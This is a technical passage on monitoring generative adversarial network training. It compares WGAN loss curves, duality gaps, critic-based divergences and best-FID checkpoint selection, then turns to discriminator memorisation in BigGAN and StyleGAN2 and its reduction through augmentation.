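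They also found that training sometimes became unstable at high learning rates, or when the critic's optimiser used momentum, as Adam does by default. In those cases the loss blew up as the samples got worse. They reported using the loss curve to check their experiments "repeatedly and without failure".

The two successful runs are weak evidence on their own, since samples usually improve during a successful run and any quantity that falls steadily will appear to track them. The failed and unstable runs are more informative, because their curves stopped falling or rose when the samples stopped improving or got worse. The contrast with the ordinary GANs' curves also helps, though both sets of plots cover few runs and rely on quality judged by eye.

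Gulrajani and colleagues plotted the score gap of a WGAN-GP on bedroom photographs to show that the gradient penalty preserves this property. The gap fell and levelled off towards a minimum. This is stronger evidence of convergence than of a link to quality, since a curve can also level off when the samples are mediocre. They warned that the gap stops tracking quality once the critic overfits, and demonstrated this by training on only 1,000 handwritten digits.

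### Comparing one curve with another

Arjovsky and colleagues did not claim to have found a new way to score generative models. The unknown scale factor depends on the critic's architecture, so a final value of 3 with one critic isn't necessarily better than a value of 5 with another. The clipping range also affects the scale. In the one-weight example, doubling the range doubles the whole curve for the same generator. A critic of limited size may also miss real differences, so one can't tell how close the estimate is to the true distance.

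Huang and colleagues followed the same rule when they tested three critic architectures on rotated digits. They compared the heights of curves only within a single critic, and compared only the shapes across critics. Unlike the Jensen–Shannon estimate, the Wasserstein estimate didn't saturate for any of the three critics as the rotation angle grew.

### How far the loss is from the distance

Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, argued that the loss is not a meaningful approximation of the Wasserstein distance. They trained a WGAN-GP critic on two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for 300,000 steps. In normal training, the critic typically trains for ten steps or fewer between generator updates. The exact distance between the two sets was 41.21, but the critic's estimate was about ten times smaller,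 even after they divided it by the critic's steepest measured slope to correct for the scale factor.

This test is somewhat harsh because both sets consist of real photographs from the same collection. If the split was random, much of the 41.21 reflects which photographs happened to land in which set, and a critic could find that difference only by memorising the photographs. This objection applies less to a second test, which used points in a plane arranged in eight clusters. The true distance at the end of training in that test was still 6.92 times the corrected loss.

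Another obstacle is the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate. The error in a distance estimated from n samples shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions the data really occupy. Stanczuk and colleagues cite an estimate that d is around 20 for common image datasets, which means that halving the error takes about a million times as many samples. They extrapolate that it would take more than 10²⁰ points to bring the measured distance between two samples from the same 20-dimensional bell curve down to 0.1.

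Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019), in *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?*, had earlier compared several methods on batches of 64 images. One of them, the c-transform, doesn't limit the critic's slope. It computes the score of each generated image y from the scores of the real images x_j in the batch:

$$f^c(y) = \min_j \left(\lVert x_j - y\rVert - f(x_j)\right)$$

The c-transform automatically enforces the dual's constraint within the batch. On handwritten digits with a small fully connected critic, the average error was 0.82 for the c-transform and 14.89 for the gradient penalty. On celebrity faces, the errors were 2.84 and 48.00. But the batches came from two halves of the same dataset, so their underlying distributions were nearly identical and the distance between batches was mostly due to chance. A critic trained over many batches should learn to ignore chance differences,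 which raises its error on this measure.

### A more accurate distance gives worse images

Mallasto and colleagues then trained face generators with each method for 50,000 generator steps. The c-transform tracked the distance between batches much better than the gradient penalty, but its faces were blurry and looked like averages of groups of faces. The gradient penalty gave the best images, and weight clipping had produced nothing recognisable by then. Stanczuk and colleagues repeated the comparison between the c-transform and the gradient penalty at higher resolution with a stronger architecture and got the same result.

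They traced the blur to the batch distance itself. They measured the average distance from random batches of real celebrity photographs to three other batches. The distance was 47.91 for a batch containing only copies of the average face and 39.44 for a batch of blurry cluster centres, each the point with the smallest total distance to the faces in its cluster. A batch of different real photographs was farther away than either. A generator that produced perfect samples would therefore have a higher loss than one that produced blurry averages.

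The geometry of high-dimensional data explains this. In a 100-dimensional standard normal distribution, a typical point is about 10 units from the centre but about 14 from another random point. Choosing the best pairing between two batches shortens the second distance, but it often remains longer than the first. In experiments with normal distributions, Stanczuk and colleagues found that above about 15 dimensions, the centre was closer to a batch of real samples than a second real batch was. They also proved that, among all distributions on k points, the one on the k cluster centres is closest to the dataset.

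Even with larger batches, pixel distance would still be a poor measure of how similar two images look to people. Two photographs of the same person in different light can be further apart than photographs of unrelated things. When Stanczuk and colleagues replaced the critic with a smoothed version of the batch distance, computed directly, the faces were again blurry and lacked variety. Huang and colleagues had earlier trained generators directly on the Wasserstein distance between samples, which produced decent but blurry digits and meaningless CIFAR-10 images.

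### What the curve can still show

Most of the evidence against the WGAN loss concerns its accuracy as a distance, which matters little for judging whether a run is making progress. An estimate that is ten times too small can still fall whenever the samples improve. The inaccuracy may even help, since the score gap of a critic that detects blur could follow visual quality better than the true pixel-based distance would.

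The face experiment of Stanczuk and colleagues counts against the trend, because the WGAN-GP loss didn't fall even though the samples kept improving. They explained that the loss reflects how well the generator does relative to the critic, the same problem that ordinary GANs have. Their networks, dataset and method of limiting the critic's slope all differed from those in the original bedroom plots, so it isn't clear which difference was responsible.

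A falling score gap is therefore reasonable evidence of progress only within a single run, with one critic architecture and fixed settings, and only if the critic is well trained and hasn't overfitted. A flat gap is as ambiguous as a flat loss in an ordinary GAN. The published curves show that the loss can follow quality, but there are too few of them to estimate how often it does.

### Whether the Wasserstein loss gives better samples

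A loss curve that is easier to interpret doesn't necessarily come with better images. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven GAN losses on four datasets, trying 100 random settings for each loss on each dataset. They used the same architecture for all but one method, which needs an autoencoder as its discriminator. They then retrained the best settings 50 times. The table gives the mean FID and standard deviation for three of the losses, excluding outlier runs.

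| Loss | Handwritten digits | Fashion items | CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating | 6.8 ± 0.5 | 26.5 ± 1.6 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 55.0 ± 3.3 |
| WGAN, clipping | 6.7 ± 0.4 | 21.5 ± 1.6 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 41.3 ± 2.0 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 ± 5.0 | 24.5 ± 2.1 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 30.0 ± 1.0 |

Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any loss consistently beats the non-saturating one. Both Wasserstein versions did much better on faces, but WGAN-GP did much worse on handwritten digits. The study didn't test the loss curves, because they chose the best point in each run by FID, computed every five epochs.

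It also found no loss significantly more stable than the others across settings. Gulrajani and colleagues had reported that WGAN-GP was much more stable than the standard loss, but they varied the architecture instead. Of 200 random architectures, 147 reached a moderate quality threshold only with WGAN-GP, 42 with both WGAN-GP and the standard loss, and 11 with neither.

### Recent use of the curves

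Recent papers disagree about what a critic's loss is useful for. The survey *Image Generation Models* (2026) still describes the score gap as an estimate of the Wasserstein distance. *On the Use of WGANs for Super-Resolution in Dark-Matter Simulations* (2025) gives the same interpretation but says researchers don't typically use the loss to measure quality, select models or decide when to stop training. It treats the loss curves as a check on stability.

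Others use the loss curves when deciding when to stop training. *Coherent Load Profile Synthesis with Conditional Diffusion* (2025), which generates electricity demand patterns, tried training a WGAN for 100 epochs, for 200 epochs, and until the loss curves looked favourable. Stopping at around 2,000 iterations gave the best results.

In *GAN-Diff* (2026), a WGAN-GP critic's loss rose from −23.99 to −4.71 over 50 epochs, which is the expected direction when samples improve. The paper describes this as smooth convergence. It also rules out mode collapse because the pixel values in its recorded samples varied by more than a small minimum, but a generator that produced the same face every time would pass that test.

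The loss curves in *A Generative Deep Learning and Explainable Machine Learning Framework* (2025), a paper on generating images of porous materials, are harder to interpret. The critic's loss stayed near −2.5 while the generator's loss drifted upwards. The paper interprets this as stable learning against an improving critic, but says the critic may have been trained too far. The critic's loss was also flat in the failed bedroom run, and the generator's loss could have drifted because the overall level of the critic's scores shifted. The paper also compared generated images from several epochs with the training images by eye, a sensible precaution when the critic's curve is flat.

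A trained critic's scores may also help judge individual outputs. *Wasserstein GAN-Based Precipitation Downscaling with Optimal Transport for Enhancing Perceptual Realism* (2025) sharpens coarse rainfall maps and compares the critic's score for each result with its score for the true high-resolution map. Where the sharpened map scored much higher than the true one, it often looked better than the output of a non-adversarial network. The paper illustrates this with three cases chosen for their extreme score differences. In one of them, the true map itself appeared to contain unrealistic patterns.

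## What can be monitored in place of the loss

A GAN's loss measures each network against an opponent that keeps changing. Grnarova and colleagues instead freeze each network and test it against an opponent trained to beat it. Other measures compare generated samples with real data, without using an opponent.

### The duality gap

At some point in training, freeze both networks. Train a new discriminator to exploit the frozen generator and a new generator to fool the frozen discriminator. The duality gap is the difference between the resulting values of the game:

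$$\mathrm{DG}(D,G) = \max_{D'} M(D',G) - \min_{G'} M(D,G')$$

Here M is half the value function V. The first term is high if some discriminator can tell the generated samples from real data, and the second is low if some generator can fool the current discriminator. The gap is never negative, and it is zero only at a pure Nash equilibrium of the game.

Grnarova and colleagues proved that, for networks of unlimited capacity, the gap is at least as large as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The first term is half the ideal discriminator's value, which is JSD(p, q) − log 2. The second term is at most −log 2. If a generator reproduces the data distribution exactly, each image contributes ½p(x)[log D(x) + log(1 − D(x))], which is at most −p(x) log 2, so the total is at most −log 2. The worst-case generator can only lower this total. Subtracting the second term from the first leaves at least JSD(p,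 q).

The first term, which Grnarova and colleagues call the minimax loss, is also useful on its own. It requires only samples from the generator, so it works for any model that can be sampled from. In theory, it ranges from −log 2 for a perfect generator to 0 for the worst.

The two-outcome example, in which the data are split 50/50, shows how the measures differ:

| Generator | Discriminator | True JSD | Minimax loss | Duality gap |
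|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | untrained, 1/2 everywhere | 0.102 | −0.591 | 0.102 |
| 90/10 | ideal for this generator | 0.102 | −0.591 | 0.607 |
| 60/40 | ideal for this generator | 0.005 | −0.688 | 0.061 |
| 50/50 (perfect) | ideal, 1/2 everywhere | 0 | −0.693 | 0 |

Unlike the ordinary losses, both new measures can distinguish the first row from the last. But the duality gap still depends on the discriminator. It rises sixfold between the first two rows, although the generator stays the same, because the trained discriminator gives the rarer outcome a much higher score and a new generator could exploit that by producing only that outcome.

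### Estimating it

Grnarova and colleagues approximate the worst-case opponents by copying the current networks and training each copy for a fixed number of steps against the other network, which stays frozen. They split the real data into three parts and use one to train the GAN, one to train the opponents and one to compute the gap. If they used the same images to train the opponents and compute the gap, an opponent that had memorised those images would look stronger than it was.

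In their comparison of GANs on CIFAR-10, Grnarova and colleagues trained the opponents for only 150 steps. This short training probably helps the minimax loss distinguish between generators. Arjovsky and Bottou found that a new discriminator could learn to separate even good samples from photographs almost perfectly, which would put the loss near 0 for almost any image generator. With short training, the loss reflects how quickly a discriminator can find differences between samples and photographs, as well as how large those differences are.

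### How well it tracks quality

Grnarova and colleagues first tested the gap on points in the plane arranged in Gaussian clusters, where they could count the clusters the generator covered. They varied the learning rate to produce stable and unstable runs.

| Data | Stable run: gap | Clusters covered | Unstable run: gap | Clusters covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of 8 clusters | 0.04 | 8 | 13 | 2 |
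| Spiral of 20 | 0.14 | 20 | 1.22 | 1 |
| Grid of 25 | 0.03 | 25 | 12.09 | 3 |

The gap can be far above log 2 because a new generator may produce points that the frozen discriminator scores close to 1, where log(1 − D) is very negative. During stable runs, the minimax loss correlated more strongly with the number of clusters (−0.93 to −0.97) than the gap did (−0.59 to −0.71).

A test on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits used a generator that had collapsed to a single digit and stayed there. The gap's curve flattened, as it would after successful training, but it flattened above zero, so monitoring requires checking the curve's level as well as its trend.

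Grnarova and colleagues computed correlations with FID for four kinds of GAN on CIFAR-10. Two of the four use spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer of the discriminator can amplify its input.

| GAN | Duality gap and FID | Minimax loss and FID |
|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating loss | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| With spectral normalisation | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| With spectral normalisation and gradient penalty | 0.94 | 0.94 |
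| WGAN-GP | 0.87 | 0.90 |

They suggest that the figure is as low as 0.32 because the generator may improve while an unregularised discriminator gets worse. This matches the two-outcome example, where changing the discriminator alone changed the gap.

Neither measure needs a pretrained classifier, which matters most for data other than photographs. For a WGAN-GP trained on simulated maps of matter in the universe, the gap's correlations with errors in three physical statistics were 0.53, 0.38 and 0.71, compared with 0.40, 0.21 and 0.34 for FID.

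### Opponents that fail to move

Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues point out in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) that computing the exact gap is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Any practical estimate depends on how well the opponents train. In an earlier test by Grnarova and colleagues on the ring of clusters, five GANs kept the same ranking whether the opponents trained for 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 steps, but one good GAN's gap rose from 0.014 to 0.06. Gaps are therefore comparable only if the opponents train for the same number of steps.

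Training the opponents for longer doesn't help if the GAN has settled where both networks' gradients are zero. The opponents begin as copies of the current networks, so their gradients are also zero and training doesn't change them. Both terms then equal the current value and the estimated gap is zero, even if a better opponent exists nearby. Gradient descent on −x² fails in the same way if it starts exactly at x = 0, where the slope is zero, although a step in either direction would lower the value.

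In tests on Gaussian clusters, Sidheekh and colleagues found that the usual estimate of the gap fell close to zero under mode collapse and divergence as well as after successful training. This conflicts with the digit experiment, where the gap stayed above zero after a stable collapse, possibly because the collapsed networks differed in how close they were to a point of zero gradient. A gap near zero isn't enough to show that training has succeeded.

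Their remedy is to add small random changes to the copies' weights before training them. The estimate then still approached zero after successful training but stayed positive under collapse and divergence. It also distinguished convergence from divergence for WGAN-GPs trained on CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces. The size of the random changes is another setting to choose, and larger changes raised the estimate even for a GAN that had converged. Sidheekh and colleagues suggest a size of roughly the standard deviation of the network's weights.

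### Games with no equilibrium

Even an exact duality gap could be misleading, because a good GAN needn't be at a pure Nash equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) proved in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* that some GAN games have no such equilibrium. In one example, the data follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation above 1, but the generator can only produce normal distributions with a standard deviation of at most 1.

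The generator matches the data best when its samples have a standard deviation of 1 and the same centre as the data. The data are still more spread out than the samples, so the ideal discriminator gives higher scores to points farther from the centre. If that discriminator is frozen, the generator can lower its loss by moving off centre, which makes the match worse.

An equilibrium exists if the generator can reproduce the data exactly. But Farnia and Ozdaglar note that with a finite training set, such a generator would have overfitted the training examples. Game theory also guarantees an equilibrium in which each player chooses randomly among strategies, but ordinary training produces only one generator and one discriminator.

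They also trained three standard types of GAN on digits and on celebrity faces for 200,000 generator steps each, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000. In all six cases the generator's objective quickly fell to a better value while the images became much worse. This showed that none of the GANs had been at a Nash equilibrium.

### The proximal duality gap

In reply to this problem, Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan (2021), in *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap*, let the frozen discriminator adapt a little when it faces a new generator. They replace M in the second term with

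$$M^{\lambda}(D,G') = \max_{\tilde D}\left[M(\tilde D,G') - \lambda\lVert \tilde D - D\rVert^2\right]$$

and define the proximal duality gap as

$$\mathrm{DG}^{\lambda}(D,G) = \max_{D'} M(D',G) - \min_{G'} M^{\lambda}(D,G')$$

The penalty λ controls how far the discriminator may move from D. The larger λ is, the less the discriminator can move, and the closer the measure gets to the ordinary gap. At λ = 0 the discriminator can adapt completely, so D drops out of the formula and the measure becomes the generator's minimax loss minus the best minimax loss that any generator in its class could reach. This difference is zero for a generator that matches the data, but Sidheekh and colleagues consider it infeasible to compute, so they used λ = 0.1 and allowed the discriminator 20 optimisation steps.

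The proximal gap is provably at least the divergence between generated and real data minus the smallest divergence that the generator's architecture can achieve. A gap of zero therefore means that the generator is as close to the data as its architecture allows, which may still not be very close.

During training of WGANs with weight clipping, the proximal gap correlated more strongly with FID than the ordinary gap did: 0.96 versus 0.85 on digits, 0.74 versus 0.21 on CIFAR-10, and 0.70 versus 0.26 on celebrity faces. These results support the idea that letting the discriminator adapt matters, but they don't show that the proximal gap is better than the plain minimax loss, which also ignores the current discriminator and is simpler to compute. For the converged WGANs, the estimated proximal gap barely changed for λ between 0.01 and 1, but on the two photograph datasets it rose sharply once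 λ passed about 10.

### A new critic trained on held-out data

None of these tests established whether the measures can detect a generator that has memorized its training set. Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020) designed a measure for that purpose, called a neural network divergence, in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*. They train a new critic from scratch to distinguish generated images from held-out real ones, and the measure is the final gap between its scores for the two sets. A smaller gap is better. Scoring held-out images with the GAN's own discriminator, by contrast, can reveal overfitting in the discriminator.

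The critic is a small convolutional network trained with the WGAN-GP loss for 100,000 steps on batches of 256, so it processes about 25.6 million generated images. If the "generator" only replays 50,000 stored images, the critic processes each one about 500 times and can learn to recognise them individually. It can't do this with a generator that keeps producing new images. A minimax opponent trained for 1,000 steps on batches of 100 would process each stored image only about twice, so it would probably fail to detect the copying.

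On CIFAR-10, a WGAN-GP scored 12.9 on the critic-based measure against held-out images, better than the stored training set's 14.7 (lower is better). FID reversed this ranking, at 5.63 for the stored set and 38.6 for the GAN, even with test images as the reference. When the critic was trained against the training images instead of held-out ones, the stored set's score fell to 0.00017.

Gulrajani and colleagues also measured how many stored training images it takes to score better than a good GAN on small ImageNet pictures. It takes 1,024 images when FID is the metric and more than a million when their critic is. With a version of the critic that has a quarter as many channels per layer, it takes 32,768, which shows that sensitivity to copying depends on the critic's capacity.

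They then followed a GAN with 18 million parameters as it trained on 50,000 of these pictures. Every 2,000 iterations they trained separate new critics against training images and held-out images. Both scores improved throughout, but the training score was substantially better. This comparison, which the GAN's own losses can't provide, showed that the generator had overfitted while still improving on held-out data.

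The critic can memorise the held-out images too, which biases the score, but across 64 GANs, scores computed with 10,000 held-out images correlated strongly with scores computed with 1.29 million. The measure may also favour GANs, because the critic resembles a GAN's discriminator, and this problem is harder to fix. The best autoregressive model scored 16.17 and the best variational autoencoder 18.11, both worse than the stored training set. These scores could reflect real faults in the samples, or just the kinds of fault this critic detects most easily.

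### Keeping the checkpoint with the best FID

In current practice, researchers save versions of the generator, called checkpoints, at regular intervals, compute FID for each, and report the one with the lowest FID. Li and colleagues did this every 500 steps for their one-step image generators. *Everything at Every Scale* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, calls reporting the lowest-FID checkpoint the standard convention.

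The procedure can recover a good generator from a run that later deteriorates, but the reported score then doesn't reflect the deterioration. In one of Li and colleagues' setups, FID improved quickly, then oscillated and got worse. The gap between the critic's scores for real and generated images stayed large and almost constant, so monitoring it would not have revealed the decline. Their comparison still used the run's best FID, 14.54. *EmbeddGAN* shows, in a plot, the FID of a DCGAN trained on celebrity faces varying by up to 15 points from epoch to epoch. A single best score would not show how much luck it took to stop at the right time.

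The choice of score also affects which checkpoint is selected. In *Everything at Every Scale*, FID was lowest at 160,000 steps, but the Inception Score, an older measure that rewards recognisable and varied images, was still rising at 400,000. An average can also hide failure on part of the data. *Genome-to-Image Translation* (2026), which generates pictures of bacteria, therefore computes FID for each class and keeps the checkpoint with the best score on its worst class.

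FID is itself a noisy estimate. Borji (2021), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, warns that using fewer than about 50,000 images can make it too high, by an amount that depends on the generator. Researchers often use fewer during training to save computation. *EmbeddGAN*, for example, used 5,000 per checkpoint. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) reports an FID of 34.9 on CIFAR-10 with 50,000 images and an average of 36.6 with 10,000.

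Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, measured the noise in FID for a relative of diffusion models by training the same network 25 times and sampling from each copy 10 times. The 250 scores ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. Drawing new samples gave FID a standard deviation of about 0.14, and retraining moved it 3.2 times as much. They recommend reporting the spread over several training runs and treating differences below about 1.3% as inconclusive. GANs may well need a wider margin, given swings like those of the DCGAN.

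Choosing the lowest of many noisy scores also makes the result look better than it is. If 20 checkpoints were equally good and their scores had independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.14, the lowest score would average about 0.26 below the true value. Scoring the chosen checkpoint again with new samples removes this bias, but not the effect of a lucky training run.

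### Choosing between them

The times in the table come from Grnarova and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10.

| Measure | Needs | Cost | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duality gap | both networks and three sets of real data | 27 seconds | can be near zero after a failure, or high for a good generator |
| Minimax loss | generated samples and separate real data for training and scoring the opponent | 7 seconds | differences that a briefly trained discriminator doesn't find |
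| Proximal duality gap | the same as the duality gap, plus a value for λ | extra discriminator training at every step of the opponent generator | failures of the opponents' optimisation |
| Neural network divergence | millions of generated samples and held-out data | 100,000 critic steps per score | copying from a set too large for the critic to memorise |
| Lowest FID | a pretrained classifier suited to the data | 120 seconds per checkpoint | copying, unstable training and neglected classes |

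For photographs, FID at regular checkpoints is a reasonable default if one also publishes the whole curve. The minimax loss is the more natural choice for data without a suitable classifier. The neural network divergence takes too much computation for routine monitoring. Following the 18-million-parameter GAN took 300 separate critics, or 30 million critic steps if each trained for the standard length. It makes more sense to compute the divergence at a few checkpoints, against both training and held-out data, to check for overfitting.

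## How the discriminator overfits its training data

Comparing the scores that the GAN's own discriminator gives to training and held-out images takes much less compute than training new critics. This check detects overfitting only in the discriminator, which can overfit badly while the generated images still look good.

### Why overfitting starts in the discriminator

Only the discriminator receives real images, and it receives the same ones repeatedly, while the generated images are new in every batch. With 2,000 training photographs, the discriminator will have processed each one 250 times after 500,000 real images. It can lower its loss by learning what distinguishes photographs from generated images in general or by learning to recognise those 2,000 photographs, and the loss doesn't favour either solution.

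The formula for the ideal discriminator, p/(p + q), shows where recognition leads. In training, p describes n stored images, each with probability 1/n, and not the whole variety of possible photographs. A generator with continuous outputs has essentially no chance of hitting any stored image exactly. The ideal scores are therefore:

- 1 for every training image
- 0 for any other image the generator can produce
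- undetermined for an image that is neither in the training set nor within the generator's reach, because the formula gives 0/0

A discriminator that has fully memorised its training data has zero loss even if the generator samples perfectly from the true distribution, so its low loss is not evidence of poor samples. A real network can only approximate this memorisation, but a large one can come close on a small dataset.

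The generator's updates depend on how the discriminator's score changes around the generated images. For the ideal discriminator above, the score is flat there, so it gives no direction for improvement. *Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in practice, an overfitted discriminator penalises everything except the exact training images, and its gradients become uninformative. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2020) found that the gradients became very simple during training. The discriminator came to rely on a handful of features, so the generator's images could be nonsense in every other respect.

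Memorising also reduces what the discriminator learns from the real images. With the original loss, the slope of a real image's loss with respect to the raw score has size 1 − D, where D is the probability the discriminator gives that the image is real. An image with D = 0.999 therefore contributes 500 times less to the next update than one with D = 0.5.

### Two experiments on handwritten digits

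In the WGAN-GP paper, Gulrajani and colleagues trained large, unregularised WGANs on 1,000 random MNIST digits. They plotted the negative critic loss, which is essentially the score gap, for the training digits and held-out digits. The two curves separated with both weight clipping and the gradient penalty. With the gradient penalty, the training curve gradually rose while the held-out curve fell.

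The critic is trained to raise the plotted quantity, so when it overfits, the training curve rises and the held-out curve falls, the reverse of the loss curves in ordinary overfitting. As the critic learns to recognise the training digits, it can widen the gap between their scores and those of the generated digits. It doesn't recognise the held-out digits, so their scores move towards those of the generated ones. Gulrajani and colleagues concluded that the critic was overfitting faster than the generator.

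Changes in the critic alone could produce both the training curve and the held-out curve, so neither curve reliably shows whether the samples were improving. If the score gap were read as a distance, the training curve would imply that the samples were getting worse, and the held-out curve that they were getting better. The Lipschitz constraint doesn't rule out such changes in the critic. For example, a critic that scores each image by minus its distance to the nearest training image satisfies the constraint and still gives the training images the highest scores.

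In *Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack*, Shateri, Messina and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary GAN on MNIST and plotted the distribution of discriminator scores at several points during training. In the first epochs, training and test digits both scored high and generated digits scored very low. By epoch 100, all three had similar scores. After several hundred epochs, the training digits scored high again, but the test digits now scored low, almost exactly like the generated ones. The generated digits still looked realistic, so poor sample quality doesn't explain their low scores.

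They describe the usual measure of this effect, the generalisation gap:

$$g = \mathbb{E}[\phi(D(x_{\text{train}}))] - \mathbb{E}[\phi(D(x_{\text{test}}))]$$

Here φ is either the logarithm or the identity function. A gap near zero means that the discriminator scores training and held-out images about the same on average. Both good and useless discriminators can have a gap near zero, since one that outputs 1/2 for every image has no gap.

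### BigGAN's discriminator

A small dataset is easy to memorise, but a discriminator can also memorise more than a million photographs. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN and trained it on ImageNet. The discriminator's loss approached zero during training, then jumped when training collapsed. To test for memorisation, the researchers measured how often discriminators from before the collapse classified ImageNet photographs as real. The discriminators did so for more than 98% of training photographs and 50–55% of validation photographs, regardless of the regularisation method.

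The discriminator for 128-by-128-pixel images had 88 million weights, fewer than 90 per training image, so it couldn't have stored the photographs themselves. But it only had to classify each image as a training image or a generated one, and a few distinctive features may be enough for that.

Brock and colleagues describe the validation result as no better than random guessing, but what it implies about how the discriminator works is less clear. A participant in the online discussion *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?* asked why the figure wasn't close to 0%, since a discriminator that accepted only its training images would reject every validation photograph. A discriminator with a good general test for realism would accept nearly all of them. The participant tentatively suggested that the network behaves arbitrarily on images unlike those it was trained on. That fits the 0/0 case above,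 where training doesn't determine the score of a real photograph that the generator wouldn't produce.

The discriminator may have generalised a little. The test used only real photographs, so 50% is the share of those it accepted. Random guessing would also accept half of the generated images, but the discriminator's near-zero training loss suggests that it was rejecting almost all of them. If so, it could still separate validation photographs from generated images better than chance. The result is therefore strong evidence of memorisation but weaker evidence that the discriminator learned nothing general.

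When Zhao and colleagues trained BigGAN on only 10% or 20% of CIFAR-10, the discriminator's training accuracy quickly reached nearly 100%, while its validation accuracy fell below 30%. Even with the full dataset, the gap between the two kept growing during training.

### Whether memorising is a fault

Brock and colleagues thought the discriminator's role was to distil the training data into a useful signal for the generator, not to generalise, so they didn't regard memorisation as a failure. BigGAN's results support this to some extent, since its images were the best of their time even though its discriminator failed on held-out photographs. Using a smaller discriminator or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, should have made memorising harder, but both harmed training. A gradient penalty at its suggested strength prevented collapse but lowered the Inception Score by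 45%.

The BigGAN paper suggests that memorisation may cause sudden spikes in the size of the discriminator's weights. BigGAN uses a hinge loss, which is zero for a real image whose score is above 1. A discriminator that had memorised its data would therefore receive almost no correction from real images, while generated images kept pushing its scores down. Eventually it would misclassify many real images at once and receive a large correction, causing a spike. If this were right, raising the threshold of 1 should have reduced the spikes, because more real images would then contribute to the loss. Raising it by up to a factor of three neither reduced the spikes nor prevented collapse.

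Most of the evidence against their view comes from later work. When Zhao and colleagues altered the images the discriminator receives to make memorising harder, BigGAN's FID improved from 7.62 to 6.80 on the full ImageNet dataset and from 25.37 to 13.28 on a quarter of the data. Memorising probably reduced the original model's sample quality somewhat, even if cruder ways of preventing it lowered it more.

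Brock and colleagues also trained BigGAN on 292 million photographs from JFT-300M, a collection internal to Google. Training stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of iterations, whereas on ImageNet it typically collapsed after about 165,000. At 2,048 images per batch, 165,000 iterations make more than 250 passes through ImageNet, while even 500,000 would make only three or four through the larger collection. This fits the idea that repeated images contribute to collapse, but the larger collection also differs in content and variety, and Brock and colleagues did not report testing that run's discriminator on held-out images.

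### How quality depends on the amount of data

Karras and colleagues studied the effect of dataset size by training StyleGAN2, a leading image generator at the time, on random subsets of FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 face photographs. They computed FID against the full collection. In every run, FID improved similarly at first, then stopped improving and began to rise. This happened earlier with smaller subsets.

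They also plotted the discriminator's raw scores, where 0 corresponds to a probability of 1/2. The scores of real and generated images overlapped at first, then drifted apart on either side of zero. FID began to rise at about the time most of the overlap disappeared. The scores of held-out faces also drifted away from those of the training faces and towards those of the generated ones. This points to overfitting, whereas separation between real and generated scores alone could just mean that the discriminator had become good at its task.

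Zhao and colleagues give figures for StyleGAN2 on FFHQ at 256 by 256 pixels, with and without two remedies, their own DiffAugment and the adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA) of Karras and colleagues.

| Training images | StyleGAN2 | With ADA | With DiffAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 6.16 | 5.46 | 5.05 |
| 10,000 | 14.75 | 8.13 | 7.86 |
| 5,000 | 26.60 | 10.96 | 10.45 |
| 1,000 | 62.16 | 21.29 | 25.66 |

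StyleGAN2's scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't include the later rise in FID. On 1,000 cat photographs the effect was larger still, with an FID of 182.85 for plain StyleGAN2, 43.25 with ADA and 42.26 with DiffAugment.

The scores for the smallest sets need some caution. Karras and colleagues calculated the FID of a hypothetical generator that only replays its training images. With 1,000 faces, ADA reached the same FID as this generator, so FID could no longer be used to distinguish them.

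### Augmenting what the discriminator sees

The standard way to reduce overfitting in an image classifier is to augment the training images by randomly shifting, rotating or recolouring them, so that the network rarely receives the same input twice. In a GAN, augmenting only the real images teaches the generator to produce shifted, rotated and recoloured images. ADA therefore randomly transforms every image the discriminator receives, real or generated, including during generator updates.

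Karras and colleagues built 18 transformations, tested them in groups, and kept the 12 that change geometry or colour. They apply each one with the same probability p, so at p = 0.2 only about 7% of images skip all 12.

The discriminator then rarely receives an unaltered image, yet the generator can still learn to make unaltered ones. Suppose all the real photographs are upright, and the augmentation turns an image with probability p to one of four orientations chosen at random (one of which is upright). If a share u of the generated images is upright, the upright shares after augmentation are:

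$$\text{real: } (1-p) + \tfrac{p}{4} \qquad\qquad \text{generated: } (1-p)\,u + \tfrac{p}{4}$$

For any p below 1, these agree only if u = 1, so the generator has to make every image upright. At p = 1 they agree for every u, so the generated images no longer have to be upright. Karras and colleagues call this leaking. They proved that a transformation can't leak if the original distribution of images can in principle be recovered from the augmented one, even if the individual images can't be. Blacking out 90% of the images is safe by this criterion, because the remaining 10% still follow the original distribution.

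When p is close to 1, the difference between the two shares becomes too small for training to detect reliably. In the rotation experiment, the generated images always had the correct orientation when p was below about 0.85, and Karras and colleagues took 0.8 as a practical limit.

An earlier method, balanced consistency regularisation, trains the discriminator to give an image and its augmented version the same score. Karras and colleagues found that this lets the augmentations leak into the generated images. If the discriminator gives shifted and unshifted faces the same score, the generator isn't penalised for producing shifted ones. As a result, the average of 10,000 generated faces was visibly blurred.

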